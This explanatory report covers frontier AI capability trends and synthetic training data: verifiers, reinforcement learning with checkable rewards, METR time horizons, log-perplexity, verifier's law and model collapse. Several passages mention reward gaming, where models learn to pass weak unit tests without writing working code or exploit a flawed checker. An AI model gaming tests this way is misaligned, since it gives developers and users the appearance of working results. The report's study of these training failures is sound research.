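# Near-term capability gains in frontier AI models and the role of synthetic training data

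## How frontier models are trained and how their progress is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In December 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers build them in stages, starting from very large collections of human writing and code. They supplement these with synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model or a program.

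People who follow these models closely disagree about what the next one to two years will bring. Capabilities could rise well above the earlier trend in nearly every field. Gains could instead stay uneven, steep in domains such as mathematics and programming, where a reliable, easily run procedure (a verifier) checks whether an answer is right, and slow in fields such as business strategy, where no such procedure exists. Or progress could plateau.

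The evidence from November 2026 partly supports each side. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by the models useful. Performance is also uneven within programming work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's autonomous agents at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that performance on real work lags far behind the benchmark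 curves and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to speed up. In a post summarised by Mint's *Explained*, he wrote that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

These claims concern different stages of training and rest on different measures, which is a large part of why they are hard to compare.

### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

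Training begins with pretraining. A program cuts text and code into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable next time. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens of text. The usual rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, gives a total of about 2 × 10^25 operations.

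Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because exam sheets often list one question after another. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers typically show the model examples of good answers, then train it on human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems with known answers, without worked examples or preference judgments. The model writes perhaps sixteen separate attempts at a problem, such as an integral, and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. The training program then raises the probability of the text in the successful attempts and lowers it for the failures. The common variants compare attempts with one another, so a problem contributes nothing when every attempt receives the same mark. Where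 no verifier exists, developers can substitute a rubric reward, a score from a judge model that follows written criteria, but the training then depends on how good the judge is.

How much each training stage contributes to a model's abilities affects how broad future gains will be. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of those abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to elicit them. On that view, a better base model should help in many fields. Reinforcement learning looks narrower. tmychow points out that serving customers with many different uses would require training on a very large set of domains, and that training in one area can damage another. For example, models tuned for chat play worse chess than models closer to their pretrained state. Pachocki calls his account simplified and concedes that algorithmic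 progress can make the stages harder to distinguish.

### Four kinds of synthetic data

The phrase "synthetic data" covers four practices with quite different limits. A school exercise on compound interest is enough to tell them apart.

Rewriting is the mildest way to make synthetic training data. A model turns an existing web page, such as a rambling forum thread about savings accounts, into a clean textbook passage or a set of questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the original page, but errors in the page can survive the rewrite, and the model can add new ones.

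In distillation, a stronger model writes worked solutions to thousands of interest exercises and a weaker model trains on them. The weaker model can improve quickly and cheaply, but it usually does not get far past its teacher by copying alone. Distillation therefore better explains how other developers catch up with the frontier than how the frontier advances.

A laboratory with the world's best model has no stronger model whose outputs it can train on. It can instead have its model attempt each exercise many times, check the results against an answer key and train on the correct attempts. The answer key adds information the model lacked because it identifies which attempts were right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same signal continuously and also makes use of the wrong attempts. The laboratory still needs exercises with known answers, and the model must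 get each one right at least occasionally.

When programs generate tasks and a verifier checks the answers, training no longer depends on existing exercises. A program can easily create compound-interest problems by drawing a random sum, rate and term and computing the answer. For software, a program can delete one function from a working project and use the project's unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended) to determine whether the model's replacement works. The supply of practice then depends mainly on computing power and the quality of the checks. If the tests are weak, the model learns to pass them without necessarily writing code that works.

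No one can write an equivalent program that decides whether a merger was wise. Developers can still rewrite texts about mergers, or copy a stronger model's analysis of one, but they cannot filter the output with the same confidence.

Synthetic data was already in routine use by mid-2024. Tmychow lists it among the techniques that let GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.6 match or beat GPT-4 at an estimated quarter to an eighth of its size. The list also includes preference training and better-quality text late in training, so the comparison does not show how much synthetic data contributed.

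### Three measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, is informative only for a while: early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale, using the kind of statistics with which exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$. The expected score is

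$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

and a fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so only differences between models mean anything, and small differences mean little. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38.

A single index value per model is convenient, but it doesn't show how uneven the gains are, which is the point in dispute. A large rise in mathematics with none elsewhere can produce the same value as a moderate rise everywhere. Naam adds that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because their makers need answers that a machine can mark.

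METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. To compute it, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software and research tasks. Each model then attempted each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted to the results gives the probability of success for each task length, and the horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

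A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person two hours. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The error is larger at the top of the range, where too few tasks remain that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks.

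Log-perplexity measures the base model, before any post-training. A developer takes text that the model has never seen, records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower log-perplexity is better. *Heaven knows I'm perplexed now* derives perplexity as the exponential of log-perplexity, so $e$ raised to minus the log-perplexity is a typical probability for the right token. A log-perplexity of 0.913 means $e^{-0.913} \approx 0.40$, or about 40%, and 0.761 means about 47%. These values are close to those OpenAI reports for GPT-4 and for a 2026 model that began to resolve open mathematical problems. The percentages assume natural logarithms, which are standard for cross-entropy loss, OpenAI's other name for log-perplexity. With base-2 logarithms,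 they would be 53% and 59%.

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which drops sharply when a model makes a confident mistake. If a model gives the right token a probability of 90% on one occasion and 10% on the next, the arithmetic mean is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. The step from 40% to 47% is also larger than it looks, because probabilities multiply along a text. Over 100 tokens, the better model assigns the exact passage millions of times more probability.

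The values depend on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI's series uses a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A figure of 47% is therefore little direct indication of how a model would score on a novel or a court judgment. The measure also doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step before it answers, a weakness Pachocki lists.

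### Three meanings of "plateau"

When people say that AI has hit a plateau, they may mean that performance has stopped improving, that it is improving more slowly, or that each additional unit of computing power improves it less. Progress can slow without stopping, and the return on additional computing power can shrink while performance improves as fast as before.

Suppose, for illustration, that a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in computing power. Each 10-point gain then requires ten times as much compute as the last, so the return per unit of compute shrinks at every step from the start. But if developers increase compute tenfold every year, the score rises by 10 points a year, and a chart of the score over time would show no slowdown.

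In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, calculates that training a model one hundred times larger every two years would require ten times more capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about a fivefold increase each year. On the invented scale above, this slower growth in compute would cut the yearly gain from 10 points to a little under 7. The level would still rise, and a tenfold increase in compute would still add 10 points.

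Models can also stop improving on one measure while they keep improving on others. OpenAI's log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi infers that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the series is a measurement artefact; thezvi doubts this but allows the possibility. Benchmark scores stop rising once models reach 100%, because no unsolved problems remain. Log-perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text with certainty, but the value of that floor is unknown. Pachocki expects improvements in log-perplexity to shrink near the floor while each one corresponds to a larger gain in ability, so a slowdown on this measure would be weak evidence that ability is improving more slowly.

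### From the slowdown reports of 2024 to the models of December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, apparently improved about as much as would be expected from its extra pretraining compute. Tmychow estimated the pretraining trend from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months and which differed mainly in size. He extended the trend to the roughly tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and found GPT-4.5 at or above it. The model had seemed to confirm headlines from autumn 2024 that scaling was dead because companies were reportedly no longer getting sufficient returns from larger pretraining runs. It improved only a little on GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, a model fifty times cheaper. But buyers were comparing it with newer models that had made their gains in other ways and at lower cost.

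Much of that gain came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first, o1, in September 2024 and the full model in December. For a time, this method gave improvements comparable to those from a larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations, the next step in the old pattern, would have tied up at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the model used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, but still found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The slowdown of 2024, to the extent that it was real, was a pause in the growth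 of pretraining runs.

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, dates the next changes from his own use. He begins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of 24 November 2025, the first model whose code he found generally right without correction. Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026 and could reach a stated goal by brute force if it had the necessary tools. The last turning point came in September and October. Willison had been telling audiences that making a game fun was still a human skill. Then Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing his dull strategy game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. This is one person's verdict on his own project, but it suggests that models can also improve at tasks that have no automated test.

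By early December the newest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, whose ranking varied by benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Willison noted that it scored somewhat below Fable 5.2 on other benchmarks. thezvi thought the new model was intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and still worked mostly with Opus 5.5.

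## Why checkable answers make synthetic data useful, in theory

### From many attempts to a better model

A model that solves a type of problem only once in twenty tries can still produce a training set of only correct solutions if a reliable verifier filters its attempts. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at the compound-interest exercises, about 50 will succeed, and the developer can use the answer key to discard the rest. After the model trains on those 50, its next 1,000 attempts should include more successes, and the developer can repeat the cycle.

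How clean the training set is depends on the verifier. Let $p$ be the model's success rate and $f$ the rate at which the verifier passes wrong answers. If every right answer passes, the share of kept answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers and 50 are right ($p$ = 5%). If the verifier passes all the right answers and none of the wrong ones ($f$ = 0), the share of right answers in the training set is 100%. With $f$ = 1%, nine or ten of the 950 wrong answers also pass, and the share drops to about 84%. With $f$ = 20%, 190 wrong answers pass, and the share drops to about 21%. A small error rate does this much damage because wrong answers outnumber right ones nineteen to one before filtering, and harder problems raise that ratio. At $p$ = 0.1%, a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers leaves a training set that is about nine-tenths wrong.

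Rejecting right answers does less harm than passing wrong ones. If the verifier in the 1% case also rejects a tenth of the right answers, 45 remain instead of 50, and the share of right answers in the training set falls only from 84% to 83%. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report both error rates for MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. At a success rate of 5%, those error rates would produce a training set in which only about 12% of the answers are right.

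Even a training set that is 21% right has some use, because 21% is four times the model's own 5%. Suppose, as an idealisation, that training makes the model reproduce the mix of right and wrong answers in the set. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $1/f$, here by five, and the success rate climbs from 5% to 21%, then 57%, then 87%. The success rate rises as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for reinforcement learning. It defines $J$ as the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Its equations predict improvement when $J$ is positive, drift in no particular direction when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. When $J$ is positive, a lower value mainly slows learning. In one experiment collected by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed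 the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct verdicts.

That tolerance depends on the errors being random. Suppose instead that $f$ is 20% because a fifth of the wrong answers share one mistake, such as a rounding error, that the verifier never catches. After the first round, every wrong answer in the training set contains that mistake, so the verifier passes them all in the next round and the success rate stays at 21% instead of climbing to 87%. Training favors whatever passes, so it tends to find such patterns, and it can do worse than stall. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" in arithmetic tasks. The model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The weak unit tests found in ordinary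 training sets may be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that wrong programs that passed such tests did not become more common during training, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

### Why the base model still matters

A verifier can only select from what the model produces. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws a group of attempts at each problem, scores each attempt $r_i$ as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and gives it the weight

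$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every weight is zero and nothing in the model changes.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^{16}$. At $p$ = 5% this is about 44%, so more than half of the problems yield a correct solution to train on. At $p$ = 0.1% it is about 98%, so about one problem in 63 yields one. More attempts help, but at $p$ = 0.1% it takes roughly 690 to have an even chance of at least one success.

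The podcaster Dwarkesh calculates in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* that one right-or-wrong verdict provides at most $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average, where $p$ is the model's success rate. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. Pretraining reveals the correct token, which provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is now the probability the model gave that token. At a probability of 0.1%, this is about 10 bits. Reinforcement learning is therefore least efficient when the model rarely succeeds.

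In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that produced it 3.52% of the time before reinforcement learning reached 99.9%. A smaller model that started at 0.48% reached only 10%, and a third that never produced it in 10,000 samples still never did after training. Differences in size or earlier training could explain part of this contrast. But when the researchers first used worked examples to raise the smaller model from 0.48% to 14%, the same reinforcement learning took it to 98.7%.

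Partial credit can help a model learn to solve a problem it rarely gets right. On a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from about 4% to 10% with a right-or-wrong reward, and to 92% when a judge model also rewarded five intermediate steps. But the researchers had taken those steps from the known solution, so the reward contained much of what the model had to find. When they started with a version of the model whose success rate they had pushed down to zero, neither reward raised it.

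The relevant success rate is how often the model produces a complete solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates three situations. In the easiest, the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes them frequent. In a harder one, the model can do each step separately but almost never chains them together. In the hardest, the model lacks some of the steps and probably needs other training data first. In Qu's tests with three small models, mastering every step did not help if no complete solution appeared during training, but a modest number of examples that combined the steps allowed large gains.

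### The gap between generating and checking

The method helps most where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can invent in a moment but which would take years to test.

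*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as how much more often an answer is right when a verifier picks it from several than when the model gives only one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes that these answers must differ from one another. A model that always writes its most probable answer produces the same answer every time, so even a perfect verifier cannot improve on it.

Wei used the asymmetry to formulate what he calls verifier's law, the claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. By his five conditions, an interest exercise is much easier to verify than advice on a merger.

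| Condition | Compound-interest exercise | Advice on a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Experts may disagree even years later |
| Fast: a verdict takes seconds | Yes | The outcome takes years |
| Scalable: one can check many solutions at the same time | Yes | Each merger happens once |
| Low noise: the verdict tracks quality closely | Yes, if the key is sound | Luck and the wider economy affect the outcome |
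| Continuous reward: one can rank solutions by quality | Partly, by distance from the right figure | Only as far as the judges agree |

The low-noise condition corresponds to a small $f$ in the filtering formula, and the continuous-reward condition allows the partial credit that helped in the AIME experiment. None of the five conditions covers the model's starting success rate. Cook's primes easily meet the first four, yet a model that never finds the factors has no successes to learn from, and a near miss earns no useful credit. Wei's restriction to tasks that are possible to solve excludes this case, but it also makes the law hard to refute, since one can always claim that a task that resists training is impossible.

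His evidence is weaker than the word "law" implies. He observes that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to verify. But he concedes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare against. The law is best read as a tendency, and results also depend on the base model.

People can also make more tasks checkable by doing the hard part of the checking once, in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases do the same for code that would be tedious to read. Wei still expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to verify.

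### Can a model learn anything new from its own output?

One common objection would sink the whole method if it were right: a model's output comes from the model, so training on that output cannot add anything the model lacked. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state this precisely. Let $X$ be the truth about a task, $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds of training, and $I(X;Z_t)$ the number of bits that the model carries about the truth. If all the training data for the next round comes from the current model, the data processing inequality applies. This theorem rules out any increase in information about a source through further processing of data from it, so

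$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$$

In practice, when models train repeatedly on model output, each round loses a little information through sampling error. This is one way to understand why quality and variety decline, a problem called model collapse.

The theorem is correct, but it describes a closed loop. A verifier adds verdicts $S$ from outside, and the limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

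where the last term is what the verdicts reveal about the task beyond what the model already carries. Sampling supplies variety, and the verdicts select from it. This removes the proof that improvement is impossible. It does not prove that improvement will happen, because the new expression is still only an upper limit.

This reply works well for a human-made answer key but poorly for the interest exercises. The model almost certainly already contains the formula for compound interest, and every answer follows from it, so a learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the verdicts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more extreme case. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. By the classical measure it learned next to nothing, because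 the rules already determined everything. The paper concludes that this measure is wrong for real learners and proposes "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, which computation can increase. On this account, a verified solution is worth training on because it stores the result of a search that the model would otherwise have to repeat. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not show whether the extracted structure helps with any particular task.

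If the verdicts supply the information, gains should stop when the verdicts no longer come from outside the model. Experiments with majority voting come close to testing this. In these experiments, the training program counts an attempt as right if it agrees with the most common answer among the model's own attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that such training raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. In longer training on large problem collections, however, every self-generated reward in one study eventually collapsed, after about 1,000 steps in the most stable settings. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In one experiment, adding correct labels from outside the model for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only if the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather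 than at random.

The closed-loop argument predicts the collapse. Explaining the early gain requires the other reply, because voting adds computation but no outside knowledge. Voting works for a while because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. At the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because few wrong attempts matched a wrong majority.

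Random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on newer problems, and two other model families improved little or got worse. The Qwen model could reconstruct the rest of more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, so it had probably seen many of them in pretraining. A higher score after reinforcement learning therefore does not show on its own that the model learned anything from the verdicts on its answers. Convincing evidence requires fresh problems and a comparison run with random rewards.

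### Four routes to a broad jump

Practice with a verifier explains steep gains in mathematics and programming, but it is no direct reason to expect better answers on tasks that are hard to check, such as advising on mergers. Li and colleagues see the capacity to verify as the bottleneck and suggest that extending it may matter more than scaling data or computing power alone. Gains could still become broad if base models improve, skills carry over from checkable tasks, substitute verifiers work elsewhere, or AI speeds up AI research.

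A better base model starts with higher success rates in many fields at once. If $p$ on some class of problems rose from 0.1% to 5%, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success would rise from under 2% to 56%, and an almost useless verifier would become useful. Tasks without a verifier would benefit directly. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) supports this route by proving that post-training can succeed only if the base model places enough probability on good answers, and that next-token prediction tends to increase this probability. But the paper also warns that cross-entropy can predict later performance poorly, which weakens OpenAI's log-perplexity series as evidence.

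The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's account that values below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Both fields are largely checkable, so the account is consistent with either narrow or broad gains. A cleaner test would be to give two base models the same post-training and have experts blindly rate their work on tasks that no verifier covers. Higher ratings for the better base model would be evidence for this route, while gains confined to checkable tasks would be evidence against it.

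In theory, training on checkable answers helps in other areas because all correct solutions are graded alike. Li and colleagues argue that this keeps the model from being tied to one wording or subject, so what it learns should transfer. They cite a judge model trained only on the correctness of mathematical answers. It outperformed judges with domain-specific rewards in code, logic and general reasoning, though most of these areas also have right answers.

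Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to the market for training environments built for web browsers and Excel, which laboratories would hardly need if skills transferred well. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because training a common skill once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. A stronger test would be to train a model on mathematics and code alone, then have experts blindly rate its negotiation or editing. Improvement there would strongly support transfer. If the model improved only in skills for which someone had built an environment, that would count against it.

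Substitute verifiers, such as rubric rewards, would bring the method itself to other tasks. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents in all areas of knowledge work will come with machine-checked lists showing that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is novel. Accuracy and consistency look much closer to checkable than novelty. The danger is that a substitute verifier will accept too many wrong answers, a share the filtering formula calls $f$. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's, which raised $f$ from 32% to 83%. At a success rate of 5%, that increase would reduce the share of kept answers that are right from 14% to 6%, barely better than no filter. If judge scores and independent expert ratings rose together through a long training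 run, that would be good evidence for this route, while a rise in judge scores alone would be evidence against it.

Faster AI research could improve base models, learning methods and verifiers together. The research is partly checkable, since a training run's loss is an objective and finely graded measure. It fails the speed condition at full scale, where a run can take months, and a trick that works in a small model may not work in a large one. Dwarkesh finds it implausible that automated researchers who lack a child's basic ability to learn from experience would discover how to build it. His doubt applies more to a sudden leap to human-like learning than to steady efficiency gains. OpenAI's loss curve fell much faster in 2026, but according to The Free Press Journal, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.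 The case for this route would be stronger if log-perplexity fell faster than spending on chips and staff could explain, and if the resulting models also improved at work that no program can grade. It would be much weaker if AI did most of the experimental work for a year and progress per unit of computing power stayed on its old trend.

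## Experiments with synthetic text in pretraining

Pretraining does not use a verifier. A model trained on a forum thread about savings accounts learns to continue it whether or not the advice is sound. The argument for synthetic data in checkable domains, which relies on filtering out wrong answers, therefore does not apply to pretraining. Developers still use synthetic text there, mainly because good human text is limited. If it works, it should improve the base model and therefore performance in many fields, including those where a program cannot check answers.

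### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the public web holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their full paper, first posted in 2022 and later revised, starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion. They judge that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that reusing this part multiplies its value by three to five.

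The largest training sets of early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and such sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth gives about 330 trillion tokens, which is roughly how the team estimates when a single training run would use the whole stock of text. Their median estimate is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date would be earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal for a given amount of computing power, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

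In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date because carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections did, and because repeating text harmed training less than expected. The current date could move for similar reasons. The full stock is enough for an optimally trained model using 5 × 10^28 operations, about 2,500 times GPT-4's total. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that after the text runs out, developers could keep enlarging models on the same text, for a gain equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computing power, before reaching a plateau.

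Training data runs short sooner in some fields than in others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English, and notes that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Hiring writers would not close the gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating text at about half that rate. But Villalobos and colleagues judged at the time that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow domains such as mathematics and coding.

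### How often a model can reread the same text

The cheapest way to stretch the stock is to repeat it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters on varying amounts of repeated text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. From all the runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

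$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first reading, and $R^*$ is a constant estimated at about 15. Four readings are then worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen are worth 10.5 times, and no number of readings is worth more than 16 times. The formula overestimates the value of very many readings, because in runs with as many as 44 readings the loss began to rise partway through training, which the formula does not model.

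In the same experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training data doubled the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on natural-language tasks.

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a moderate amount of repetition, so repeating text does not add to the supply. Synthetic text might add to it, if a model learns more from a page and a new version of that page than from the same page twice.

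### Model collapse

The main theoretical worry about pretraining on synthetic text is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues made widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In their set-up, the first model trains on human data, and each later model trains on a dataset generated by the one before it. The output becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this decline mainly to lost information about the original data.

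The simplest mathematical version replaces the language model with a bell curve. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the last one, the variance converges to zero and the curve shrinks to a single point. Suppose the human data have a variance of 100 and each generation sees only ten samples. The usual estimate of the variance, the average squared distance from the sample mean, is on average nine-tenths of the true value, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The expected variance therefore falls to 90 after one generation, 81 after two, 35 after ten and 0.5 after fifty.

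Correcting for this bias does not solve the problem. Dividing by nine instead of ten keeps the variance at 100 on average across many chains of models, but only because the variance grows very large in a few chains. A typical chain still loses about nine-tenths of its variance in 20 generations. Larger samples do help. With 1,000 samples per generation and no correction, the expected variance after 20 generations is still 98.

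Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), reply that the damage comes from discarding the human data. When they kept it and added each generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred. Estimating a simple average, such as the typical length of a sentence, shows why. Let one unit be the squared error left after estimating the average from one batch of human data. If each round replaces the old batch with samples from the latest model, every round adds another unit of error. If each round instead keeps the old data and adds a batch of samples, the new samples make up only $1/t$ of the data in round $t$, so they shift the average by $1/t$ as much and add only $1/t^2$ units of error.

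| Round | Squared error if new samples replace the old data | Squared error if new samples join the old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human data only) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.60 |
| Limit | none | 1.64 |

The right-hand column is bounded but never drops below 1. The modeller would have done better to stop after the human data, and 20 batches of human data would have cut the error to 0.05. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on human data alone.

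Other researchers dispute that accumulation is a remedy. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, some argue that it only delays collapse, and Dohmatob and colleagues find that collapse persists in mixtures of human and synthetic data. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the complete loss of information about the original distribution, whereas other authors count any shortfall relative to human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues have a good case under the stricter definition, as do their critics under the looser one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) supports keeping a high enough share of human data in every round, a practical rule that fits both definitions.

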